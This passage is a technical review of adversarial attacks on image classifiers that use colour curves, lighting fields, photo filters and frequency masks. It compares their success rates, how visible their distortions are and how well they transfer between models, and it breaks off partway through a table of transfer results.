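The parameter $\theta_i$ sets how much the curve rises over piece $i$. The numerator adds the full rise of every piece below $x$ and the matching fraction of the rise over piece $k$. Dividing by the sum makes the curve end at 1, so the values 0 and 1 never change. Red, green and blue each have their own curve. Optimization starts with every $\theta_i$ equal to $1/K$, so $F(x) = x$.

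For example, with four pieces and $\theta$ = (¼, ½, ¼, ¼), the values of $\theta$ sum to 1¼, so the pieces rise by 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. A pixel at brightness step 102 of 255 has the value 0.4, which lies 60% of the way along the second piece. Its new value is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44, or about step 112. A pixel at 0.3 lies 20% of the way along the same piece and darkens slightly to 0.28.

AdvCF limits the curve rather than the change to any pixel, by keeping each $\theta_i$ between $1/K$ and $\epsilon/K$. Here $\epsilon$ bounds the curve's parameters, whereas the L-infinity bound limits pixel changes. All parameters stay positive, so the curve never falls, and a brighter value in one channel stays brighter than a darker one. ACE has a softer constraint, described in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) as a penalty $\nu\sum_i(\theta_i - 1/K)^2$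 for moving away from the starting values.

Each step of AdvCF computes the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner margin loss with respect to $\theta$, moves $\theta$ a fixed distance against it, clips $\theta$ to its limits and applies the new curve to the original image. Zhao and colleagues usually set $\epsilon = 16$ and $K = 64$, which gives 192 parameters for a colour image, and took 100 steps. On 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, AdvCF fooled Inception v3 88.7% of the time. Its success rate was between 94.9% and 99.5% on AlexNet, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. On four networks that recognize scenes, it was at least 98.0%.

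The attack depends heavily on the gradient. When Zhao and colleagues instead sampled curves at random within the same limits, the attack was much weaker, even with ten times as many trials. Adding pieces to the curves made the gradient search more successful but the random search harder.

They also steered the curve towards the look of two popular Instagram filters by penalizing the adversarial image's distance from the filtered photograph. The classifier's accuracy was 95.1% on the original images. The Instagram filters alone lowered it to 86.2% and 87.8%, while the adversarial versions lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%. Nearly all the damage therefore comes from searching for a colour change that fools the classifier, rather than from an ordinary change of colour.

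### Smooth regions and edges

Unlike a convolution, the curve ignores a pixel's neighbours and is nonlinear. Doubling every pixel value doubles a convolution's output, but the example curve maps 0.2 to 0.16 and 0.4 to 0.44. The curve therefore has no fixed gain for each frequency, and its effect on a pattern depends on the pattern's brightness.

The perturbation, $F(x) - x$, depends only on the old pixel value:

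| Old value | New value | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The perturbation usually changes slowly where brightness changes slowly, as in a clear sky. At an edge between a wall of value 0.3 and a door of value 0.4, it jumps from −0.02 to +0.04. The perturbation therefore has edges wherever the photograph does, and these edges contain high frequencies.

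A steep curve can bring out fine detail even in smooth regions, because the slope of each piece multiplies the local contrast of the pixels in it. Piece $k$ has slope $K\theta_k/\sum_i\theta_i$. In the example, the slope is 1.6 in the second piece and 0.8 elsewhere. With 64 pieces and $\epsilon = 16$, the limits allow slopes from about 0.06 to 13, and each piece covers only four of the 255 brightness steps. A steep piece could turn faint grain into visible texture or split a gradual change of tone into bands. Zhao and colleagues describe pixel-wise perturbations as high-frequency and the colours of AdvCF images as more homogeneous, but they base this on example pictures.

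### A lightness curve that can fall

*ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar curve to lightness alone. It converts the image to Lab, a colour space in which L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. The attack fits one curve of 64 pieces to L and leaves a and b unchanged, so it has a third as many parameters as AdvCF.

Huang and colleagues also let the curve slope downwards, by allowing negative parameters. They argue that people readily accept unusual light and shade, because adding or moving a lamp can change which parts of a scene are brighter. The attack starts from random parameter values between −0.2 and 0.8, so about a fifth of the curve's pieces slope downwards at first.

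Two constraints keep the image natural. The new lightness must stay between the darkest and brightest values of the original photograph, which prevents over- and underexposure. A second term in the loss rewards large values of $|\theta_i|$, because a piece with a parameter near zero is flat and gives many pixels almost the same lightness.

Huang and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50:

| Version of the curve | Success rate |
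|---|---|
| Always rising | 84.3% |
| Always rising, with both constraints | 74.0% |
| Allowed to fall | 94.2% |
| Allowed to fall, random start | 99.0% |
| Allowed to fall, random start, both constraints (the final attack) | 97.5% |

Letting the curve fall raises the success rate, but it can also add higher frequencies. For example, four pieces with $\theta$ = (½, −¼, ½, ¼) turn a smooth ramp from black to white into one that rises to 0.5, falls back to 0.25 and then rises to 1. This creates a dark band that the original ramp did not contain. Neither constraint forbids this, and the second discourages flat pieces.

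Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on 50 real objects. They photographed each object, computed an adversarial version of the photograph with a simpler curve of 16 pieces, and rearranged the lights by hand until the scene resembled that version. New photographs fooled the network in 80% of cases. Huang and colleagues do not give a success rate for ordinary rearrangements of the lights, so it is unclear how much the optimised curve contributed.

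### Illumination fields

A curve treats all pixels of the same value alike, wherever they are. An illumination field does the opposite: it multiplies each pixel by a factor that depends only on its position $p$,

$$x'(p) = V(p)\,x(p).$$

If the factor changes slowly across the frame, the field is low-frequency by construction. The perturbation, $(V(p) - 1)\,x(p)$, is not quite as smooth, because it contains a scaled copy of the photograph. Where $V$ is 0.8, for instance, the wall and door of the earlier example change by −0.06 and −0.08. But the field adds no edges of its own, and it cannot brighten one side of an edge while darkening the other, as the curve did. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log x' = \log x + \log V$, so in log space the attack adds a smooth pattern.

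Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, built an attack on vignetting, the darkening towards the corners that many lenses produce. Their field is a product of three factors. Two of them depend on the distance $R$ from the centre of the image:

$$A = \frac{1}{\big(1 + (R/f)^2\big)^2}, \qquad G = 1 - \alpha R.$$

$A$ describes the natural loss of light away from the centre for a lens of focal length $f$. At a distance of half the focal length, it reduces brightness to 64%. $G$ adds further darkening, and the third factor describes the camera's tilt with two angles. The attacker sets only $f$, $\alpha$ and the two angles, each within a fixed limit. Two penalties push $f$ up and $\alpha$ down, which keeps the vignette mild.

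This attack rarely succeeds. Tian and colleagues therefore added a version in which $G$ can take a different value at every pixel. A penalty keeps $G$ close to the formula inside a closed curve around the centre, and the attack adjusts the curve as well. On ImageNet-type photographs, the success rates were:

| Version | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
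| Four numbers | 9.4% | 15.0% | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| A value for every pixel | 96.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Outside the closed curve, the objective does not require neighbouring values of $G$ to be similar. The high success rates in the second row are therefore weak evidence of how well these networks classify images under a smooth change of light.

An earlier attack stays smooth and still has more freedom than a vignette. Medical images often have a bias field, a gradual unevenness in brightness that comes from the way the machine records them. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, optimised such a field for chest X-rays. They write its logarithm as a polynomial in the pixel coordinates $u$ and $v$:

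$$\log V = \sum_{t,\,l} a_{t,l}\, T_\theta(u)^t\, T_\theta(v)^l, \qquad t + l \le 10.$$

A 16 × 16 grid of control points defines $T_\theta$, a smooth warp of the coordinates. The attack tunes both the coefficients $a$ and the warp. One penalty pushes many coefficients towards zero, and another keeps the warp small.

The networks' only task was to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs. The attack succeeded 38.7% of the time on ResNet-50, 34.5% on DenseNet-121 and 33.5% on MobileNet, while most of the pixel-wise attacks in the same test reached 100%. When the researchers dropped the polynomial and optimised the field pixel by pixel, they could fool ResNet-50, but the field looked like noise.

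A further test suggests that much of the attack's success comes from the slowest variations. The success rate on ResNet-50 was 38.3% with all terms of the polynomial and 18.8% without the terms in which either coordinate has a power below three. Part of the drop may be due to the attack having fewer numbers to tune. The size of the control grid made almost no difference, so the warp seems to have added little.

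### Colour shifts by region

Colour attacks can also change each region of a scene separately. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) first runs a segmentation network to divide the photograph into regions such as sky, person or wall. In Lab colour space, it then adds one random number to the a channel of each region and another to the b channel. It leaves lightness unchanged before converting the image back to RGB.

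The permitted shifts depend on what the region shows:

| Region | Permitted colours after a full shift |
|---|---|
| Person | No change |
| Vegetation | Between green and yellow |
| Sky and water | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | Any shift |

The first trials apply a small fraction of each random shift, and later trials apply more, until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the trials run out. The search needs only the classifier's output. On ImageNet it fooled ResNet-50 on 91.7% of images, ResNet-18 on 93.4% and AlexNet on 99.5%. Without the rules for sensitive regions, the rate on ResNet-50 was 94.8%, so the rules, which keep skies blue and people unchanged, lower it by only about three percentage points. Zhao and colleagues measured a lower rate, 60.2%, on Inception v3 with 500 trials.

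The ColorFool paper describes its perturbations as low-frequency. This is accurate within a region, where the added a and b values are constant, but the colour shift changes abruptly at the border between two regions. These borders come from the segmentation map, so a mistake in the map can create an edge in the middle of a uniform surface.

An older attack, SemanticAdv, adds a single random shift of hue and saturation to the whole picture rather than treating regions separately. In the ColorFool tests, it fooled ResNet-50 on 88.9% of images, using two parameters and up to 1,000 trials. The vignette, with four parameters, fooled the same type of network on 9.4% of a different set of images. The number of parameters clearly does not determine an attack's strength. SemanticAdv can change a picture far more, for example by turning a face green, than a mild vignette, which only darkens the corners.

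*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes its idea of natural colour from other photographs. The researchers collected 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object, such as cars or mountains. The attack picks distributions for the objects in the image, blends them into a target and recolours every pixel by

$$x' = T(x - \mu) + \mu',$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average colours of the image and the target, and $T$ is a 3 × 3 matrix. It keeps the most harmful of 50 random targets and then adjusts each entry of $T$ by at most 0.2 with momentum steps. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and uses the best result. The success rate on ResNet-18 was 92.9%, but this includes the 16.1% of images that the network got wrong without any attack.

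The matrix acts on colours linearly, so it can only mix and rescale patterns already in the Lab channels. It cannot produce the bands that a bent curve can, although converting the result back to RGB and clipping it may add some new frequencies.

Two other attacks use gradients to change colours more flexibly. ReColorAdv learns a function that maps each colour to a new one, using all three channels together. A penalty makes similar colours change in similar ways, and a bound limits the change to each pixel. cAdv keeps only the picture's lightness and uses a trained colouring network to restore the colours from a few hints, which the attacker optimises. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, ReColorAdv fooled Inception v3 on 90.0% of images and cAdv on 93.0%.

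### Networks that imitate a filter

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* introduced FilterFool, which optimises a small neural network instead of the settings of a filter. The network receives the photograph and produces a perturbation $\delta$. It learns to imitate the change $\delta_e$ that an ordinary filter would make to the same photograph, by minimising

$$\lVert\delta - \delta_e\rVert^2 + \eta\,\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(\delta, \delta_e)\big)$$

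together with an adversarial loss. SSIM is a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Training stops when the image fools the classifier and the imitation is close enough, or after 3,000 steps.

Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. The adversarial loss is designed to move the prediction into a different group, so mistaking one breed of dog for another is not enough. It lowers the scores of every label in the original group and raises the highest score outside it. By comparison, an iterated pixel-wise attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image but produced a label from another group on only 40.5% of them.

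FilterFool fooled ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and AlexNet on 99.9% to 100% of images, even when a wrong label counted only if it came from another group. The ordinary filters fooled classifiers far less often. A log transformation, which brightens dark areas, fooled ResNet-50 on 6% of images, and a strong gamma correction, which also brightens the picture, did so on 39%.

FilterFool's version of the log transformation looks almost the same as the ordinary one, with an average SSIM of 0.98 or 0.99, yet it fools the classifier every time. Given the 6% figure, its small deviations from the ordinary filter must cause most of the misclassifications. The loss limits the size of these deviations but not their spatial frequency, and FilterFool's network can produce a different value at every pixel. FilterFool is thus closer to a pixel-wise attack hidden within a filter than to a learned curve.

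Some of the filters FilterFool imitates are themselves high-frequency. Detail enhancement, for example, separates a photograph into a smooth version and the remaining detail, then amplifies the detail. FilterFool's predecessor, *EdgeFool* (2019), uses only this filter. Its network learns to produce the smooth version, and small adversarial errors in that version carry over into the amplified detail. EdgeFool fooled the same three networks on 98.1% to 99.5% of images.

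### Combinations of ready-made filters

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, search for one sequence of photo filters that works on all images. They imitated five Instagram filters: Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark. Each has two parameters, the intensity of its effect and a strength $s$ that blends the filtered image $x^*$ with the original:

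$$(1 - s)\,x + s\,x^*.$$

The search imitates natural selection and needs no gradients. An outer algorithm keeps a population of filter sequences, recombines them and occasionally swaps one filter for another. An inner algorithm tunes the parameters of each sequence. The sequences that best fool the classifier and escape a detector survive to the next round. To keep the pictures natural, Baia and colleagues inspected filtered images beforehand and limited each parameter to a range in which the images looked acceptable.

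They optimised the sequence on 200 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and tested it on the other 9,800. Depending on the inner algorithm, it changed a small convolutional network's prediction on 56.3% to 63.8% of them. That is a high rate for ten parameters and a choice of order, all of which stay the same for every image. However, CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the researchers do not report how often the same filters would change a prediction at ordinary settings.

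### Five attacks in one test

Huang and colleagues ran several of these attacks on the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | What it fits to each image | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | Random colour shifts by region | 90.6% | 84.1% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| ACE | Colour curves | 96.8% | 95.7% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| ALA | A lightness curve | 97.5% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
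| EdgeFool | A network that sharpens detail | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| FilterFool | A network that imitates a filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two attacks that use a network to adjust individual pixels do best, but a curve defined by 64 numbers comes within four percentage points of them. The distortions differ in size, so these results don't compare the attacks at equal strength. ColorFool is also at a disadvantage because it doesn't use gradients.

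None of the five attacks keeps its perturbation below a frequency cut-off. The two that use a truly smooth field (the four-number vignette and the polynomial bias field) had much lower success rates in their own tests. Smoothness may not be the only reason, since both also had penalties that kept the change in brightness mild. A fair test would compare a smooth field with a colour curve on the same images at the same PSNR.

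### A filter in front of the lens

An attacker with access to a camera might alter every picture it takes by placing a physical filter in front of it. Zhang and Wang simulated such a filter in *ADVFilter* (2022). It bends light instead of colouring it, and they model it as a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp that moves a few control points and shifts the rest of the image with them. Each point has four parameters: two coordinates, a distance and an angle. The loss rewards wrong answers and penalises both long movements and a large difference from the original image. With 16 points, or 64 parameters, a single warp fooled a classifier on about 90% of handwritten nines from the MNIST dataset. The success rate rose with more points up to 36, then levelled off. The movement varies smoothly across the image, but the perturbation does not, because shifting a pen stroke slightly changes only the pixels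 along its edges. Zhang and Wang left building and testing a real filter to future work.

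## How visible the distortions are

Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies can make it easier to see. Sharma and colleagues compared unrestricted and low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet photographs under the same L-infinity bound of 16/255, the limit in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The low-frequency perturbations kept only the first $n$ of 299 DCT frequencies along each axis, with $n$ = 256, 128, 64 or 32. The researchers judged the unrestricted perturbations imperceptible but could see those with $n$ of 128 or less, although the photographs stayed easy to recognize. This finding rests on their own inspection of a few example images, not on an experiment with viewers.

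### Contrast sensitivity

People see some spatial frequencies better than others. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, the inverse of the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a striped pattern of a given frequency. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, explain that the optics of the eye blur fine detail before it reaches the retina, and that the first stages of neural processing weaken it further. With plenty of viewing time, sensitivity also falls at very low frequencies, so it peaks in between. Shorter viewing times move the peak towards lower frequencies, and in a very brief glimpse people see the lowest frequencies best.

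Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, use a formula for this curve that Ahumada and Peterson developed for image compression. For horizontal or vertical stripes on a mid-grey screen, their constants give approximately

$$\frac{T(f)}{T_{\min}} = 10^{\,2.87\,\left(\log_{10}(f/5.4)\right)^2},$$

where $T(f)$ is the contrast a person needs to detect a pattern of $f$ cycles per degree. The best-seen frequency is 5.4 cycles per degree, and diagonal patterns need up to 1.4 times as much contrast as the formula gives.

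To apply the formula to Sharma and colleagues' experiment, suppose the photograph spans 8 degrees of visual angle. (On the screen Deng and Karam assume, viewed from 60 cm, a 299-pixel image spans about 9 degrees.) With $n = 128$, the finest pattern along an axis has 63.5 cycles per image, or 7.9 cycles per degree. The restriction therefore keeps the frequencies people see best and removes those between 7.9 and 18.6 cycles per degree, where the contrast needed to see a pattern rises to 6.6 times the minimum.

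Viewing distance changes this, because moving closer spreads the same cycles over more degrees.

| Viewing distance | Width of the image | Cut-off at n = 128 | Contrast needed at the cut-off | Fastest pattern in the image | Contrast needed for the fastest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 4° | 15.9 cycles per degree | 4.2 × minimum | 37.3 cycles per degree | about 100 × minimum |
| Original | 8° | 7.9 | 1.2 × minimum | 18.6 | 6.6 × minimum |
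| Halved | 16° | 4.0 | 1.1 × minimum | 9.3 | 1.4 × minimum |

Pixel-sized noise almost vanishes at twice the viewing distance, while lower-frequency patterns remain visible. At half the distance, the frequency the eye sees best is above the cut-off, and fine noise is nearly as easy to see as anything else. A claim that a perturbation is invisible therefore means little unless it specifies the viewing distance.

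Contrast sensitivity is only part of the explanation, because a low-frequency perturbation also divides its energy among fewer patterns. If two perturbations have the same total energy, but one uses all 299 frequencies along each axis and the other uses only the first $n$, the second perturbation's patterns are on average $299/n$ times as strong, or 2.3 times for $n = 128$ and 9.3 times for $n = 32$.

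### A separate limit for each frequency

Deng and Karam built contrast sensitivity into the universal perturbation attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which adds one fixed pattern to every image. They divided the pattern into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and gave each of a block's 64 DCT weights its own limit, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. The strictest limit allows a wave about 1.4 brightness steps high, while the limit on the finest diagonal wave allows about 17.

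Deng and Karam trained the perturbations on 10,000 ImageNet images and measured how often the perturbations changed ResNet-50's predictions on 50,000 others.

| Perturbation | Predictions changed | Appearance, according to Deng and Karam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal perturbation, at most 10 steps per pixel | 84.2% | Perceivable |
| Middle frequencies only | 84.9% | Fine texture, hard to see |
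| Middle and high frequencies | 91.7% | Nearly imperceptible |
| All frequencies | 93.6% | About as visible as the ordinary perturbation |

Perturbations restricted to low frequencies mainly produced colour artefacts and fooled the network much less often than those at middle frequencies. Adding low frequencies to the middle and high ones raised the success rate by only two percentage points and made the pattern visible. In the full version of the attack, many low-frequency weights were exactly at their limits, so it would probably have used more low-frequency energy with looser limits.

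Deng and Karam also judged visibility from example images. Their limits are twice the detection thresholds that the formula gives, so a viewer may still notice the distortions. Their "low" band extends to 42 cycles along each axis of a 224-pixel image, about three times the cut-off that Guo and colleagues used at $r = 1/8$.

The same thresholds give reason to doubt the claim that unrestricted perturbations at 16/255 are imperceptible. If such a perturbation changed every pixel by the full 16 steps and spread its energy evenly over all frequencies, a typical DCT weight in an 8 × 8 block would be about 16, which is above the detection threshold for 53 of the 64 patterns. Texture in a photograph can hide noise of this size, but a smooth sky or a plain wall probably would not.

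However, a low-frequency perturbation can be invisible if it is weak enough. In the white-box test of Guo and colleagues at $r = 1/8$, the typical change was 2.1 steps, at frequencies below about 2 cycles per degree on Deng and Karam's screen. The formula gives a visibility threshold of about two steps at 2 cycles per degree, and a higher threshold at lower frequencies. The low-frequency perturbations of Sharma and colleagues could reach 16 steps, which would explain why they were visible.

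### Noticeable and suspicious changes

A viewer may notice warm colours or a dark corner in a photograph without suspecting an attack, because such features can look normal. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is more realistic to test whether an image looks suspicious on its own than whether it differs visibly from the original, because people who see an adversarial image usually have no original to compare it with.

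Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF, their colour-curve attack, in a study on the crowdworking platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw an original photograph above two adversarial versions of it, made by different attacks. They were asked to imagine sharing a picture on social media and choose the version they found more acceptable. The study used 222 photographs and compared four colour attacks. Some trials showed two identical versions to check whether workers were paying attention. The researchers kept the ten most reliable judgements for each photograph, which left 262 of the 346 workers.

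Workers preferred AdvCF to ColorFool, which shifts colours region by region, in 60.1% of comparisons. They chose it in only 32.9% of comparisons with ReColorAdv, which maps similar colours to similar new ones, and 32.0% with cAdv, which recolours the picture with a neural network. Zhao and colleagues found that ColorFool often gave objects unrealistic colours and left visible errors at the borders between regions. AdvCF tended to win against cAdv when its new colours suited the objects in the scene.

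These percentages rank the four attacks but don't show whether any of them would make a viewer suspicious. Workers had to choose one version even if they disliked both, and they always saw the original, a comparison that Zhao and colleagues consider unrealistic. The study also left out pixel-wise attacks, although the same paper includes two tuned to a similar strength.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested only whether viewers noticed a difference between an ordinary photo filter and FilterFool, an attack that trains a network to imitate the filter. They showed 33 people an original photograph with both filtered versions. After seven seconds, each person said whether the two filtered versions differed. The study used 15 photographs for each of four filters, chosen to include good and poor imitations. On average, participants answered that there was no difference 83.4% of the time.

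FilterFool can therefore usually hide its adversarial changes within the effect of a filter, but the filter itself may be obvious. A strong sharpening effect would pass this test as long as both versions had it. The remaining 16.6% is also hard to interpret, because Shamsabadi and colleagues do not report how often people saw differences between two identical images.

Shamsabadi and colleagues assessed ColorFool's images with NIMA instead of human viewers. NIMA is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality, from 1 to 10, without using the original for comparison. The table gives average scores for images made to attack ResNet-50, drawn from ImageNet and from a set of private scenes in Places365.

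| Images | ImageNet | Private scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.23 | 5.02 |
| Iterated FGSM (pixel-wise) | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| DeepFool (pixel-wise, seeks the smallest change) | 4.93 | 4.95 |
| SemanticAdv (one colour shift for the whole image) | 4.80 | 5.05 |
| ColorFool without its rules for natural colours | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 5.22 |

Measured by NIMA score, ColorFool does not reduce image quality, and the pixel-wise attacks reduce it slightly. But the score hardly responds to unnatural colour. ColorFool scores no better with its colour rules than without them, although Shamsabadi and colleagues call the colours without the rules unrealistic. They also call SemanticAdv's colours unrealistic, yet its images of private scenes score slightly higher than the originals. NIMA may measure whether a picture is attractive, and a picture with unnatural colours, such as a blue lawn,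 can still be attractive.

### Why the measures disagree

Reports of new attacks usually give a single number for the size of the distortion. Simple changes to a 224-pixel image show that this number can be a poor guide to visibility. The last column assumes that the image spans 8 degrees and uses the formula above for the first two rows.

| Change | Largest change to a pixel | PSNR | Likely appearance |
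|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels, 8 steps up or down | 8 | 30.1 dB | Close to the detection threshold |
| Smooth stripes, 40 cycles across, with peaks of 8 steps | 8 | 33.1 dB | About 12 times the threshold |
| A patch covering 1% of the image, brighter by 80 steps | 80 | 30.1 dB | An obvious patch |
| The whole image brighter by 20 steps | 20 | 22.1 dB | An ordinary photograph, slightly brighter |

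Neither $\epsilon$ nor PSNR accounts for where the changes are in the image or whether the result looks natural. The checkerboard and the stripes have the same $\epsilon$, but the stripes are much easier to see, even though their PSNR is higher, which indicates a smaller change. The checkerboard and the patch have the same PSNR but look very different. The brighter photograph has the lowest PSNR but might look the least suspicious.

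Measures of distortion also conflict on real attacks. Shamsabadi and colleagues measured several attacks on ImageNet with the L-infinity norm, the total squared change and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Iterated FGSM had the smallest L-infinity norm but an SSIM of only 0.95. SparseFool, which changes a few pixels by large amounts, had the largest L-infinity norm but a better SSIM of 0.98. FilterFool's log transformation, which visibly brightens dark areas, had an SSIM of 0.97. By SSIM, this brightening is a smaller change than the pixel noise of iterated FGSM, but it is larger by the other two measures.

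Researchers also disagree about what a given PSNR looks like, sometimes within one paper. Warnecke and Rieck first describe the changes from their learned kernels as "hardly noticeable" at a PSNR above 20 dB. Later they write that the perturbations are "more visible" at 20 dB, where they can spot local blurring, and imperceptible at 30 dB. The second description is more plausible, since 20 dB corresponds to a typical change of 25.5 brightness steps and 30 dB to about 8. They report a 94% success rate for a 5 × 5 kernel at a PSNR of about 20 dB, so an attentive viewer could notice that attack.

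Sharma and colleagues judged the distortions less visible than Warnecke and Rieck did. They also called unrestricted perturbations at 32/255 imperceptible, although the PSNR would be only 18 dB if every pixel changed by the full allowance. Differences in images, screens or viewing distance might explain the disagreement.

The LPIPS metric is meant to come closer to human judgement. Machiraju and colleagues use it to argue that MUFIA, which learns a gain for each frequency, keeps images similar to the originals. MUFIA's ImageNet images have average LPIPS scores between 0.20 and 0.24, depending on the model. They call this comparable with the range for the Common Corruptions benchmark, whose average is about 0.13.

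MUFIA's images are 1.5 to 1.9 times as far from the originals as the average corrupted image. The benchmark is also a poor standard for invisibility, because people can plainly see its corruptions. An image with a score of 0.2 may still be recognizable, but the score is not evidence that viewers would overlook MUFIA's blurring and darkening.

Distortions with equal LPIPS scores can also differ in visibility. An adversarial perturbation is designed to change a network's activations, and LPIPS measures changes in the activations of a similar network. LPIPS may therefore overstate how visible a pixel-wise attack is. It also averages over the image, so an obvious flaw in one corner can score the same as a faint change everywhere. Like the other measures that compare an image with its original, it penalises a change of lighting even when the result looks natural.

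### Hiding changes in fine detail

If people see low and middle frequencies best, an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should avoid changing those frequencies. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. Their attack, SSAH, changes the network's internal representation of the image while penalising differences between the low-frequency parts of the original and adversarial images, which it extracts with a wavelet transform. The coarse shapes, colours and shading stay almost the same, and mainly the edges and texture change.

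SSAH is the reverse of the attack by Guo and colleagues, which changes only the frequencies that SSAH protects. It is closer to Deng and Karam's middle- and high-frequency version, but uses a penalty instead of fixed limits. As the distance table suggests, SSAH's changes become easier to see when a viewer moves closer or enlarges the picture, because this shifts fine detail into the range that people see well.

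The strategy can work only if models respond to detail that people barely see. Wolff and colleagues provide evidence that models do. They used a benchmark in which people saw distorted photographs, drawings and silhouettes for 200 milliseconds and sorted them into 16 categories. They then blurred the same images with a Gaussian filter 2.5 pixels wide and gave them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer that matches pictures with text, without retraining it.

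| | Error consistency with people | Choices by shape rather than texture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Model, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Error consistency measures how much two observers' mistakes fall on the same images, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The second column shows results for images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Blurring brought the model closer to people on both measures but lowered its accuracy by six percentage points. Most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tested also became more like people when the images had less fine detail.

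Gradient descent then chose the gain for each frequency. MUFIA works similarly, but here the goal was to reproduce human answers instead of causing errors, and one filter served all images. The learned filter kept mainly low frequencies and raised error consistency to 0.38. This figure may be slightly too high because the training and test images were the same. However, a filter taken from measurements of human contrast sensitivity, with no fitting to the benchmark, reached 0.365.

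The results of Wolff and colleagues help to explain why pixel-wise attacks can be hard to see, although the study did not test adversarial images. The unfiltered model used fine detail that played little part in people's answers, and a pixel-wise attacker can change that detail. An attacker restricted to low frequencies has to change patterns that people also use. How much an attacker can change unnoticed depends on the viewing conditions. The pictures in the benchmark were 3 degrees wide and appeared for a fifth of a second. At that size, the 2.5-pixel blur halves the contrast of patterns at about 5.6 cycles per degree. Someone who studies a larger picture for longer can see finer detail, and may notice changes people in this experiment would have missed.

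## Whether the distortions fool models they were not built on

Guo and colleagues showed that low-frequency attacks need fewer queries, but their attacks queried the target model directly. Transfer is a harder test because the attacker builds the distortion on a substitute model and gets no feedback from the target. Exploiting peculiarities of the substitute doesn't help fool the target.

By 2018 there were signs that smoother perturbations transfer better between models. Sharma and colleagues cite an attack by Zhou and colleagues that suppressed high frequencies to improve transfer, and an entry that won a competition that year by blurring the gradient. Neither result showed that low frequencies were responsible. Removing high frequencies also leaves the attacker with fewer numbers to tune, which might improve transfer by making it harder to overfit the substitute model.

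### Four masks with equal numbers of frequencies

To separate these effects, Sharma and colleagues ran MIM, the momentum attack, on ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide and multiplied the DCT of the perturbation by a mask of ones and zeros. Every mask kept $n^2$ of the $299^2$ patterns in each colour channel. The low mask kept the slowest $n \times n$ block. The high mask deleted the slowest $m \times m$ block, with $m$ set to leave the same number of patterns:

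$$299^2 - m^2 = n^2, \qquad m = \sqrt{299^2 - n^2}.$$

The middle mask deleted equal numbers of low-frequency and high-frequency patterns, and the random mask kept rows and columns of the DCT table at random. The value of $n$ ranged from 256 down to 32, and results for the random mask are averages over three draws. For $n = 128$, which keeps 18.3% of the patterns, these rules give the following bands.

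| Mask | Frequencies kept, along the faster axis (cycles per image) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 63.5 |
| Middle | About 95 to 115 |
| High | About 135 to 149 |
| Random | Any |

Most patterns in a square DCT table are high-frequency, so the middle mask, which is in the middle only by pattern count, tests fine detail, as the high mask does. At $n = 32$, the high mask keeps only patterns that flip at almost every pixel, and any resizing of the image would weaken them. The random mask is a better control because it has the same number of patterns but covers the whole spectrum.

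The test used 1,000 images from the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Untargeted attacks took one or ten steps at $\epsilon = 16/255$, and targeted attacks took ten steps at 32/255. There were six targets:

- NASNet-Large, a network with ordinary training
- an Inception-ResNet-v2 network with adversarial training
- the competition's four best defences, each of which processes the image before passing it to that adversarially trained network. One uses a trained denoiser, one resizes and pads the image at random, one shears, shifts, zooms and rotates it, and one applies a median filter.

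The transfer tests used perturbations built on one ordinary network, three ordinary networks together, one adversarially trained network, or three adversarially trained networks together.

The low mask beat the other three masks in every comparison. Whether it also beat the unrestricted attack depended on the target.

| Test | Low mask compared with the unrestricted attack |
|---|---|
| White-box, ordinary network | Worse |
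| White-box, adversarially trained network | Better with one step or a chosen label, but not with ten untargeted steps |
| Built on the adversarially trained network, used on the four defences | Much better |
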